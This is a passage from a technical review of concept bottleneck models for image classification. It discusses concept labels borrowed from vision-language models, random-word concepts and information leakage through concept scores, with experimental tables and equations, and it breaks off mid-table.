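*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's similarities with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a given phrase. For each training photograph, the detector searches for the concepts that a language model listed for that photograph's class. A concept counts as present only if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. The method discards concepts that never get a box.

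The boxes also provide extra training images. The method sometimes crops a photograph to one box and trains the model to predict only that box's concept, which should make the "curved beak" score depend more on beaks. But for an uncropped photograph, the concept layer receives one vector that summarises the whole image, so the score can still depend on what is outside the box. The detector also doesn't filter out every irrelevant concept. Debole and colleagues report that "a trackpad or mouse" remained in VLG-CBM's list for birds.

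A more serious problem is that the detector searches only for the concepts listed for the photograph's own class. Suppose "curved beak" is listed only for the brown thrasher. Every other species with a curved beak then gets the label "absent" for that concept, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning to recognise brown thrashers.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, by Antonio De Santis and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Learnable Concept-Based Model), tested this by replacing every concept name with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy on CUB, using only one or two concepts per prediction. When the detector instead searched every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and meaningless names, though it was slightly higher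 with the real ones. VLG-CBM's original accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts match their names.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked how often the "absent" labels are wrong. Their labels come from another detector, OWLv2, which again searches only for the concepts of the image's own class. The main version of their model treats all other concepts as absent. People audited 453 concept-image pairs from 151 images. They judged the concept to be present in 90.7% of the pairs that the detector had marked as positive, and in 72.9% of the sampled pairs where the concept had scored high but the detector had never searched for it.

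The second figure, 72.9%, comes only from high-scoring concepts, so the share of all the untested concepts that were present may be different. Still, it means training penalised the model for many correct concept scores.

A simple fix is to leave untested concepts out of the concept loss. An ImageNet model that Shi and colleagues trained this way was 81.4% accurate, compared with 81.9% for the version that treated untested concepts as absent. The fix changed the concept scores much more, raising the number of untested concepts that scored above 0.5 by an average of 106 per image. Shi and colleagues recommend the fix when the labels are incomplete, but note that the higher scores are not necessarily correct.

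Detectors also perform poorly on concepts that describe a relation or an activity. Shi and colleagues paired 236 true phrases with false ones about the same objects, such as a dog jumping to catch a frisbee and a dog resting beside it. OWLv2 detected 99.6% of the true phrases but also 97.0% of the false ones, so it found the objects but had little sensitivity to what they were doing. GPT-4o, a general model that accepts images, detected 89.4% of the true phrases and 19.5% of the false ones. GPT-4o had also helped to write the phrases, which may have favoured it, but that would not explain OWLv2's failure.

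### Borrowed labels against expert labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared concept labels from vision-language models with human labels. They gave every method the concept names that came with each dataset, so that poorly chosen concepts could not explain poor labels. They used CUB with its usual 112 concepts and CelebA with the task of predicting gender from 39 other attributes. They also used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colours, shapes and sizes, where the task is to say whether the scene contains a red pill.

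The table gives each model's precision (the share of its labels that are right), followed by its recall (the share of the human labels it recovers). LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

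The vision-language models' labels are worst on Shapes3D, the dataset with the simplest concepts. The models' training data surely included red walls and cubes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the scenes causes the errors. If they are right, a model's good labels on ordinary photographs don't show that it will label X-rays or microscope slides well.

The LLaVA figures need some caution, because the prompt began by naming the image's class. For a bird, LLaVA could have answered from general knowledge of the species without using the photograph.

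In a separate check on CUB, Antonio De Santis and colleagues found less favourable results for borrowed labels. They had GPT-4.1, a much larger model, label 293 bird attributes on 25 photographs each. It agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when given only each attribute's name. Agreement rose to 69.5% when it also received 25 example photographs, and to 74.0% when it then labelled one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25. Part of the disagreement comes from CUB's noisy human labels. Labelling ImageNet one photograph at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370.

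Debole and colleagues also trained complete classifiers on the labels from vision-language models. Here the first number is the F1 score for the class and the second is the AUC for the concepts, which measures how well the concept scores rank images with a concept above images without it. LaBo passes CLIP's similarities directly to the class predictor.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
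| Ordinary concept bottleneck model, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Same design, LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free model classifies birds in CUB almost as accurately as the human-labelled model, and is more accurate on CelebA, although its concepts are far worse. VLG-CBM has much better concepts than the label-free model on CUB but is less accurate. Choosing between these models by class accuracy would therefore often mean choosing the one with worse concepts.

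Many of these models appear to do worse than random guessing on concepts, which would give an AUC of 0.5. That is hard to believe of CLIP, so the differences between models are probably more trustworthy than the values themselves. Debole and colleagues found differences in the same direction when they scored, from 0 to 1, how far each learned concept relates to a single true concept. The human-labelled model scored 0.99, 0.74 and 0.75 on the three datasets, and the label-free model scored 0.28, 0.29 and 0.19.

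On CelebA, the model trained on LLaVA's labels also had a leakage score of 0.99, where the maximum is 1. The prompt may explain this, because it named the image's class, which was the gender that the classifier had to predict.

The study covers the small, cheap models that published methods use. Debole and colleagues note that larger models might label better but would cost more. Their results are therefore evidence against the labels these small models produce, but don't show how good labels from vision-language models could get.

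### Why a list of random words can work

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept list with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. In both cases the classifier was right more than 85% of the time on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

The explanation is short. The label-free model multiplies the image features $f(x)$ by one table of weights, $W_c$, to get concept scores, and multiplies those by a second table, $W_F$, to get class totals. Two multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

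$$W_F\,\big(W_c f(x)\big) = (W_F W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x)$$

The whole model is then an ordinary linear classifier on the features, written in two parts. Tapli and colleagues call this the "linearity problem" and address it with a framework called CBM-Suite.

Suppose a network has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that $3z_1 - z_2$ is a good total for "zebra", with positive values meaning yes. Now add two concepts with arbitrary names and arbitrary weights:

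$$\text{pizza} = z_1 + z_2, \qquad \text{jurisprudence} = z_1 + 2z_2$$

The class predictor can recover the good total exactly, as 7 × pizza − 4 × jurisprudence.

| Photograph | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Pizza | Jurisprudence | $3z_1 - z_2$ | 7 × pizza − 4 × jurisprudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Horse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Donkey | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −3 |

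This works because there are as many concepts as features. Srivastava and colleagues proved a more general result for concept weights drawn at random. If the network has $d$ features and the model has $k$ concepts, a linear classifier on the concepts can copy any linear classifier on the features with an expected squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

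Here $w$ holds the weights of the classifier being copied, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts and its network has only 2,048 features, so even random concepts would lose nothing if the class predictor could use all 4,505.

That condition suggests limiting each class to a few concepts. If the zebra total can use only one concept, it can't separate the zebra from both other animals, because the zebra has the same jurisprudence score as the horse and the same pizza score as the donkey. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed "number of effective concepts" (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM was 4 to 51 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks.

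Limiting the number of weights has two weaknesses. With three classes, an NEC of 5 leaves at most 15 concepts in the whole model. The limit also doesn't account for varied classes, which may need many concepts across all their photographs but only a few for any one of them. Antonio De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts that matter to each decision. Their "number of contributing concepts" (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up, say, 95% of a class's total, ignoring signs, averaged over images and classes. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first two make up 90% and the first three 96%, so the count is three.

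Such a limit also doesn't help if a single concept gives the class away, which is why VLG-CBM could classify birds with one or two meaningless phrases. Even with labels that don't depend on the class, models trained on random words do much better than chance at low counts. A limit makes random words less useful and comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show whether a given score means what its name suggests.

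Tapli and colleagues propose a different fix, in which two layers of weights predict the concepts, with a ReLU between them. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the model no longer reduces to a single multiplication. This removes the shortcut in the equation above, but it probably can't remove the problem entirely. The training targets are still a vision-language model's similarities, which are a linear function of that model's image vector. If the concept predictor copied them perfectly, a linear class predictor could still undo the mapping to a long list of arbitrary words, as it did with "pizza" and "jurisprudence".

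They also suggest checking the list of concepts before training. Their measure converts each image's similarities to the concepts into probabilities and computes the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all of them score about the same. Low entropy suggests that the list suits the images, but not that each score responds to the property its concept describes.

### Finding the features first

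A language model writes its list of concepts without access to the photographs, and the list can vary a lot between attempts. Shi and colleagues generated a list for CIFAR-100 five times and found an average overlap in meaning of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical lists. Other methods avoid this by finding features in a trained network and naming them afterwards.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, and a multimodal language model then summarises the images that score highest on each feature. M-CBM, by Antonio De Santis and colleagues, can start from any trained classifier. GPT-4.1 names each feature from ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the second group look similar to the first, which should discourage vague names. The prompt forbids class names.

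GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images for each name to train the concept scores. The images come from many classes, so a concept is much less likely to become a substitute for one class than in VLG-CBM. The table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5, with VLG-CBM's detector searching every photograph for every concept. DN-CBM is an earlier method that finds features in CLIP and names each one after the phrase closest to it in CLIP's embedding space.

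| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM (vision transformer) | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM loses the least accuracy, which supports the idea that it is better to derive concepts from a network's own features than from a language model. On CUB, it also beat a version of itself with random words as concepts when the NCC was 3 to 5, but from an NCC of about 10 upwards, the random words did about as well.

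Its scores also predict their labels better than VLG-CBM's do, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.62 on CUB. But each model was tested against labels from its own labelling system, so a high AUC means the concepts are learnable and consistent, though they could be consistently wrong. The naming step can also introduce mistakes. GPT-4.1 gave some mole concepts names about skin tone, probably because it misread the highlighting around the mole.

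Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) keep the language model in *S²COPE* but train it to propose better concepts. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each unlabelled photograph. CLIP scores each description by how well it picks out its photograph from a large batch, and training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. After the model was trained on nature photographs, classification accuracy on CUB using its concepts was 85.1%, up from 74.8%. Because CLIP scores the descriptions during training and later supplies the concept scores, this procedure favours phrases that produce distinctive CLIP scores, whether or not those scores reflect the named property.

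### What the name adds

When a concept has a name, a person can check its score against the image. One of Shi and colleagues' models labelled an image "barbershop" largely because of a high value for "a sign that says barbershop", although the image contained no such sign. Anyone could spot that mistake, which would have been much harder to catch in an unnamed feature. Setting the value to zero corrected the prediction.

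Concept names can also be useful for correcting a model's scores. When Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each CUB photograph, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they first shuffled the labels among the concepts, it fell to 53.5%, so the correction depends on the names matching the scores. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the detector had searched only for concepts on the correct species' list, so the labels contained information about the correct species.

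None of this guarantees that a score measures the property in its name. Shi and colleagues sampled 60 concepts from their CUB model and, for each, gave GPT-4o the highest-scoring photographs and a random selection, without saying which group was which. GPT-4o judged that 67% of the high-scoring photographs matched the concept's name, compared with 31% of the random ones. It identified the high-scoring group for 77% of the concepts, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that most of the names fit to some degree, but a sizeable minority did not fit well enough to pick out the right group. Even a perfect result would not have shown that the scores depend on the named property rather than on something that tends to appear with it.

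## Extra information stored in concept scores and embeddings

Leakage is information about the class in a concept's score or embedding beyond what the concept itself conveys. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, because accuracy depends only on whether a score is above or below 0.5, while the class predictor receives the exact score.

### How a beak score can give away the species

Suppose a model has to separate brown thrashers from curve-billed thrashers, and its only concept is "curved beak". Both species have curved beaks, so a model that used only this concept would be right half the time. But suppose the concept predictor gives every brown thrasher a score of 0.9 and every curve-billed thrasher a score of 0.6. The class predictor can then compute a total for "brown thrasher" as 20 × (score − 0.75). (The numbers are invented.)

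| | Brown thrasher | Curve-billed thrasher |
|---|---|---|
| True label for "curved beak" | 1 | 1 |
| Concept score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Total for "brown thrasher" | 3 | −3 |
| Probability of "brown thrasher" | 95% | 5% |
| Probability after setting the score to 1 | 99% | 99% |

Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A birdwatcher who sees a score of 60% will read it as uncertainty about the beak. If they correctly change it to 100%, the model switches from the right species to the wrong one.

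Joint training rewards this arrangement. A model that gave both species 0.9 would have an average concept loss of 0.11 and a class loss of 0.69. The leaking model has a concept loss of 0.31 and a class loss of 0.05, so its total is much lower if the two losses count equally. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, above about 3.2 would remove this advantage. But the model could use scores of 0.91 and 0.89 and a class predictor with larger weights. Its class predictions would stay the same, and its concept loss would be only 0.00006 higher than if it gave both species 0.9, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 10,000 to remove the advantage. A larger $\lambda$ therefore tends to shrink the differences between scores without removing the information in them.

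### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it also happens under sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives the class labels. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were absent from every remaining image, so the true concept labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A class predictor trained on the two concept scores still predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

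Concept scores leak extra information because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary, such as the one between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the scores preserve that ordering. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and a classifier using only that direction could tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked information, and they leaked more as the number of concepts grew.

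Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the effect with four clusters of points. The concept separated the upper two clusters from the lower two and was unrelated to the class. But on each side of the concept boundary, one class lay closer to the boundary than the other class did. Class accuracy was 86% with soft scores and 50% with hard scores.

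Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, with the class depending on whether at least two were present. They labelled only two of the three concepts. A classifier given the true labels of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875 for the class. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the unlabelled third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

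Havasi and colleagues then measured the effect on the CUB bird dataset. Their concept accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
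| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With the smallest $\lambda$, the model almost never got a bird's full list of concepts right, yet it identified the species about as well as any other model. Supplying the true concepts made the soft models with joint or sequential training worse, as in the thrasher example, but improved the hard models and the soft model with independent training.

### Measuring leakage

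These experiments required the researchers to know in advance what the concepts could and couldn't predict. In 2025, two groups proposed measures for use on any model with concept labels. Both groups based their measures on entropy $H$, which measures uncertainty, and mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the model's concept values $\hat{c}$ add about the class $y$ once the true labels $c$ are known:

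$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

In the thrasher example, if the two species are equally common, the true label leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. To estimate the two entropies for a real model, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true labels and another on the true labels together with the model's concept values, which can be scores or vectors. The difference between the classifiers' average losses is the estimated leakage.

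They tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. In almost every setting, the estimates fell when they reduced that information. How steadily the estimates fell depended on the kind of classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. A few estimates in the smallest settings were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The measure therefore seems better suited to comparing models than to determining exactly how much information one model leaks.

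Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate information about the class from information about other concepts. In the notation of Espinosa Zarlenga, the two kinds of leakage occur when

$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$$

A "curved beak" score can reveal more about the species, or about another concept such as "streaked breast", than the true beak label does.

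Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to weak training on the concept labels, an incomplete concept list, or a class predictor of the wrong form. The XOR task is an example of the last cause. Its concept list is complete, but a single layer of weights can't solve the task from pure scores, so the concept predictor has to put part of the answer into the concepts.

Separate measures for embeddings detected leakage in every concept embedding model tested. This fits Saralajew and colleagues' finding that such a model's predictions cannot be rebuilt from the scores it displays.

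Embeddings can also hold information irrelevant to the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports an experiment in which models had to identify an object's shape in the computer-generated Shapes3D scenes. The scene's orientation was not on the concept list and had nothing to do with the shape. The vectors of a concept embedding model still removed 41% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 21% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 43% for a network without concepts.

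### Passing on only zeros and ones

Hard scores can't carry the extra information in the thrasher example, because 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with two digits removed, accuracy was 67% with soft scores and 51% with hard ones.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar test on photographs, using shuffled concept labels. With these labels, a model whose predictions depend on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance. Hard models stayed at or near chance, but the label-free model was almost as accurate as with the true labels. When models trained on the true labels were given the correct concepts, the hard model's accuracy rose and the label-free model's fell sharply.

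Hard scores remove information about uncertainty that can be useful to the class predictor. Lockhart and colleagues try to keep this information with Monte Carlo dropout, running the concept predictor many times with randomly chosen units switched off, converting each result to zeros and ones, and averaging them. On data where uncertainty about the concept was a clue to the class, this raised accuracy from 52% to 95%. On the digits, accuracy stayed at 50%, as it should. Averaging the soft scores instead gave 65% on the digits, so that version still leaked information.

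Hard models also usually predict each concept separately, so they can give some probability to impossible combinations such as fur and scales. To address this, Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, using the image and the concepts already predicted. It had the best concept accuracy in the table above and came within one point of the best soft model on species. Training it on CUB took about five times as long as training the soft models, with 200 passes through the data at 83 seconds each against 60 passes at 53 seconds. The hard models also had a larger class predictor than the soft ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

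Hard scores can still leak information. For example, a model might include the concept "red wing", which neither thrasher has. If the concept predictor wrongly outputs 1 for every curve-billed thrasher, that error identifies the species. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns about such leaks through irrelevant concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images such as digits.

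### Making room for missing concepts

If models leak because the concept list is incomplete, adding labelled concepts helps when they supply the information the class predictor was missing, but adding irrelevant ones gives the model more places to store extra information.

A simpler approach is to add unlabelled units in the hope that they capture the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added one such unit to their model, which had labels for two of three concepts. The new unit did not consistently represent the missing concept, and it sometimes held information about the two labelled ones. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the training loss assigned the missing concept to that unit.

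They also tested concept whitening, which adjusts a layer so that its concept units are uncorrelated. Each concept could still be predicted from the units for the others. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $z$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with $z^2$ is zero, even though $z$ determines $z^2$.

Havasi and colleagues had more success with a side channel, a set of unlabelled yes-or-no units alongside hard concepts that the model learns from labels. With an incomplete concept list, it raised accuracy to the level of the leaking soft model. A small extra network can estimate the side channel's values from the known concepts alone, so a user can also ask for a prediction that uses no hidden information. Comparing predictions with and without that information gives a completeness score:

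$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

This score is the share of the available information about the class that the concepts provide. A score well below 1 means that important concepts are missing.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. Side channels do make a model less interpretable, because a user cannot read the unlabelled units. But Havasi and colleagues found that interventions worked as well with the side channel as without it on hospital records, and almost as well on CUB, where models trained on only one or two groups of concepts gained less from interventions at first.

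### A penalty on everything except the named concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual training objective never creates a bottleneck, because the concept loss trains each unit to encode its concept but no term penalises it for encoding other information. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds that penalty.

Let $z_j$ be the model's representation of concept $j$. If it holds only that concept, then the image $x$ gives no further information about $z_j$ once the true label $c_j$ is known. In symbols, $I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = 0$. This quantity can be written as an average distance between two distributions:

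$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\big]$$

The first distribution describes $z_j$ for one image, and the second describes it across all images with the same label. If every curved-beaked bird produces the same distribution, the distance is zero.

The second distribution is hard to compute, so the method replaces it with a simple one, $q(z_j \mid c_j)$. The average distance then splits into two parts:

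$$E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\big] = I(z_j; x \mid c_j) + E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\big]$$

The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side is at least as large as the leakage. Reducing the left-hand side to zero therefore also removes the leakage.

To make the penalty easy to calculate, Almudévar and colleagues use bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The network computes a centre $f_j(x)$ from the image and adds random noise to it. For a yes-or-no concept, the target $m(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The distance between two bell curves of equal width depends only on their centres, so the penalty becomes

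$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - m(c_j)\big)^2$$

Training minimises the class loss, plus $\beta$ times the concept loss, plus $\gamma$ times this penalty.

In the thrasher example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to logits of about 2.2 and 0.4. If those are the two centres, the penalties are about 0.3 and 3.4, and training pulls both centres towards 3. If there were no noise, the class predictor could still use large weights to exploit a difference between 3.05 and 2.95. The noise limits the best possible guess about which of these centres a single value came from to 52% accuracy. Interventions also become simpler, because the user's correction sets the representation to 3 or −3 instead of a value taken from the training data.

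To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes off the concept list. They measured the share of uncertainty about those attributes that a model's representations removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. Each cell gives that share, followed by class accuracy. For MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm images, the task was to identify an object's shape.

| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
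|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 35.0% / 100.0% | 19.8% / 72.1% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% / 100.0% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Minimal, low $\gamma$ | 10.7% / 92.7% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium $\gamma$ | 6.7% / 46.0% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 2.8% / 77.4% |
| Minimal, high $\gamma$ | 0.0% / 24.9% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

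The result is clearest on MPI3D, whose listed concepts contain little information about the object's shape. Two models that pass on only hard concept values were 24% accurate. The ordinary concept bottleneck model was 99.9% accurate, so most of its accuracy came from leaked information. With a high $\gamma$, the minimal model's accuracy fell to about the level that the concepts alone support.

The results on photographs are more modest. On CIFAR-10, the strictest setting removed only a small part of the extra information and lowered accuracy by about three points compared with the ordinary concept bottleneck model. On CUB, there was little extra information to measure, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from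 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB at the highest $\gamma$.

Interventions improved most with low and medium $\gamma$, especially when only some concepts were corrected. Correcting several concepts in an ordinary concept bottleneck model could increase its errors.

The method adds little computation, but the designer has to choose $\gamma$. This choice is awkward in practice because nobody has labels for the attributes missing from the list, so the leakage in the table can't be measured directly. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using measures that need only the listed concepts, and two of these measures tracked the leakage well. The penalty also needs a concept label for every training image, so it can't be applied to a model that learns its concepts from class labels alone.

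### A limit on the total information

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that passes from the image to the concepts. With $z$ as the network's internal features and $\hat{c}$ as the predicted concepts, their objective is to maximise

$$I(z; \hat{c}) + I(\hat{c}; y) - \beta\, I(x; \hat{c})$$

The first two terms reward concepts that are well supported by the features and that predict the class. The third limits how much of the image gets through. It differs from the minimal model's penalty because the total information can be split as follows:

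$$I(x; \hat{c}) = I(c; \hat{c}) + I(x; \hat{c} \mid c)$$

The first part is information about the true concepts, which the designer wants to keep, and the second is everything else. The minimal model penalises only a version of the second part. Here, a larger $\beta$ also penalises the first part, so the designer can't safely raise $\beta$ as far. In one of the two versions that Galliamov and colleagues derive, the term that trains the concepts is multiplied by $1 - \beta$, so it disappears when $\beta$ reaches 1.

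They added the penalty to several existing designs. The table shows class accuracy for the better of their two versions in each case.

| Design | Dataset | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training | CUB | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Hard, independent training | CUB | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Embeddings trained with interventions | CUB | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Hard, independent training | AwA2 (animals) | 83.6% | 83.4% |
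| Autoregressive | AwA2 (animals) | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| Soft, joint training | aPY (objects and animals) | 79.7% | 86.0% |

Accuracy rose for every design on CUB. On AwA2 the results were mixed, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The method needs no new labels or changes to the main design, but it requires estimating the information terms and choosing $\beta$.

Galliamov and colleagues also report much less leakage and more effective interventions. The higher accuracy is not evidence of less leakage. If a model depends on leaked information to make up for missing concepts, removing that information should lower its accuracy, as it did on MPI3D. On CUB, the full concept list is enough to identify the species, so limiting information may raise accuracy just by preventing the model from fitting accidental details of the training photographs.

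### Whether some leakage is necessary

Most researchers who work on leakage consider it a defect. They argue that a person can't follow a decision through its concepts if the scores also carry other information, and that a correction may erase or alter that hidden information. The thrasher example has both problems.

Espinosa Zarlenga replied in June 2026 that this view is impractical when the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is. A complete list requires someone to think of every useful concept in advance and pay for the labels. Without one, a model is either inaccurate or gets the missing information in some other way.

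He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, says that the part of the representation outside the named concepts, $r$, contains all the information about the class that the concepts lack:

$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

The second, localisation, is that correcting a concept changes the part of the representation that holds the concept's information about the class. A birdwatcher who corrects "curved beak" should then replace the beak information without destroying the rest.

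To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The term is the class loss computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true label and the other information from the image kept. He argues that minimising this term gives sufficiency under standard assumptions. Localisation is harder to enforce, but he expects it to follow because networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works.

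His main experiment uses 22 of the CUB concepts. It compares a model that receives only those concepts, with independent training, to a hybrid that also has 500 unlabelled numbers. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for the first model, though their concept scores were almost equally good (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939). The hybrid also responded better to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two class predictors used the concepts by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two runs of the model without leakage. The average was only 2.0 when the hybrid was trained without the extra loss term. So a model with a large hidden channel can still use its named concepts much as a strict model does.

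This is a strong argument against the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but a weaker defence of inspecting the scores to understand predictions. A user who looks at the 22 scores can't tell which predictions depended on the hidden numbers, which account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, and argues that a partial explanation is more useful for an accurate model than for an inaccurate one, though that depends on whether the user knows the explanation is partial.

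Another of his experiments shows that a good response to corrections can be weak evidence that a model has learned the intended concepts. He trained an ordinary network with the new loss term but no concept loss, treating 22 of its units as concepts. The model responded to corrections made through those units. Their values predicted the true concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, far below the 0.94 of the models trained on concept labels.

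### Correcting a few concepts at a time

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested the proposal under more realistic conditions in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. The new loss term covers only the case where every concept is correct, but a model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person will usually correct only a few.

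A set of corrections counts as harmful here if it raises the average class loss above its level before any correction. Sufficiency and localisation provably don't prevent this. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, and correct interventions can still do arbitrarily large harm.

In an invented example, two species differ only in whether the beak is curved, and the beak score is wrong for 10% of the photographs. A hidden unit is 1 when the score is wrong and 0 otherwise. The class predictor reverses the score whenever the hidden unit is 1, so the model identifies every bird correctly. If a birdwatcher then corrects a wrong beak score, the hidden unit stays at 1, and the class predictor reverses the corrected score and picks the wrong species. Correcting all the wrong scores therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

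On CUB, Verghese and colleagues built 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid models on each. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and measured harm as the change in average class loss.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Largest harm along the way | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
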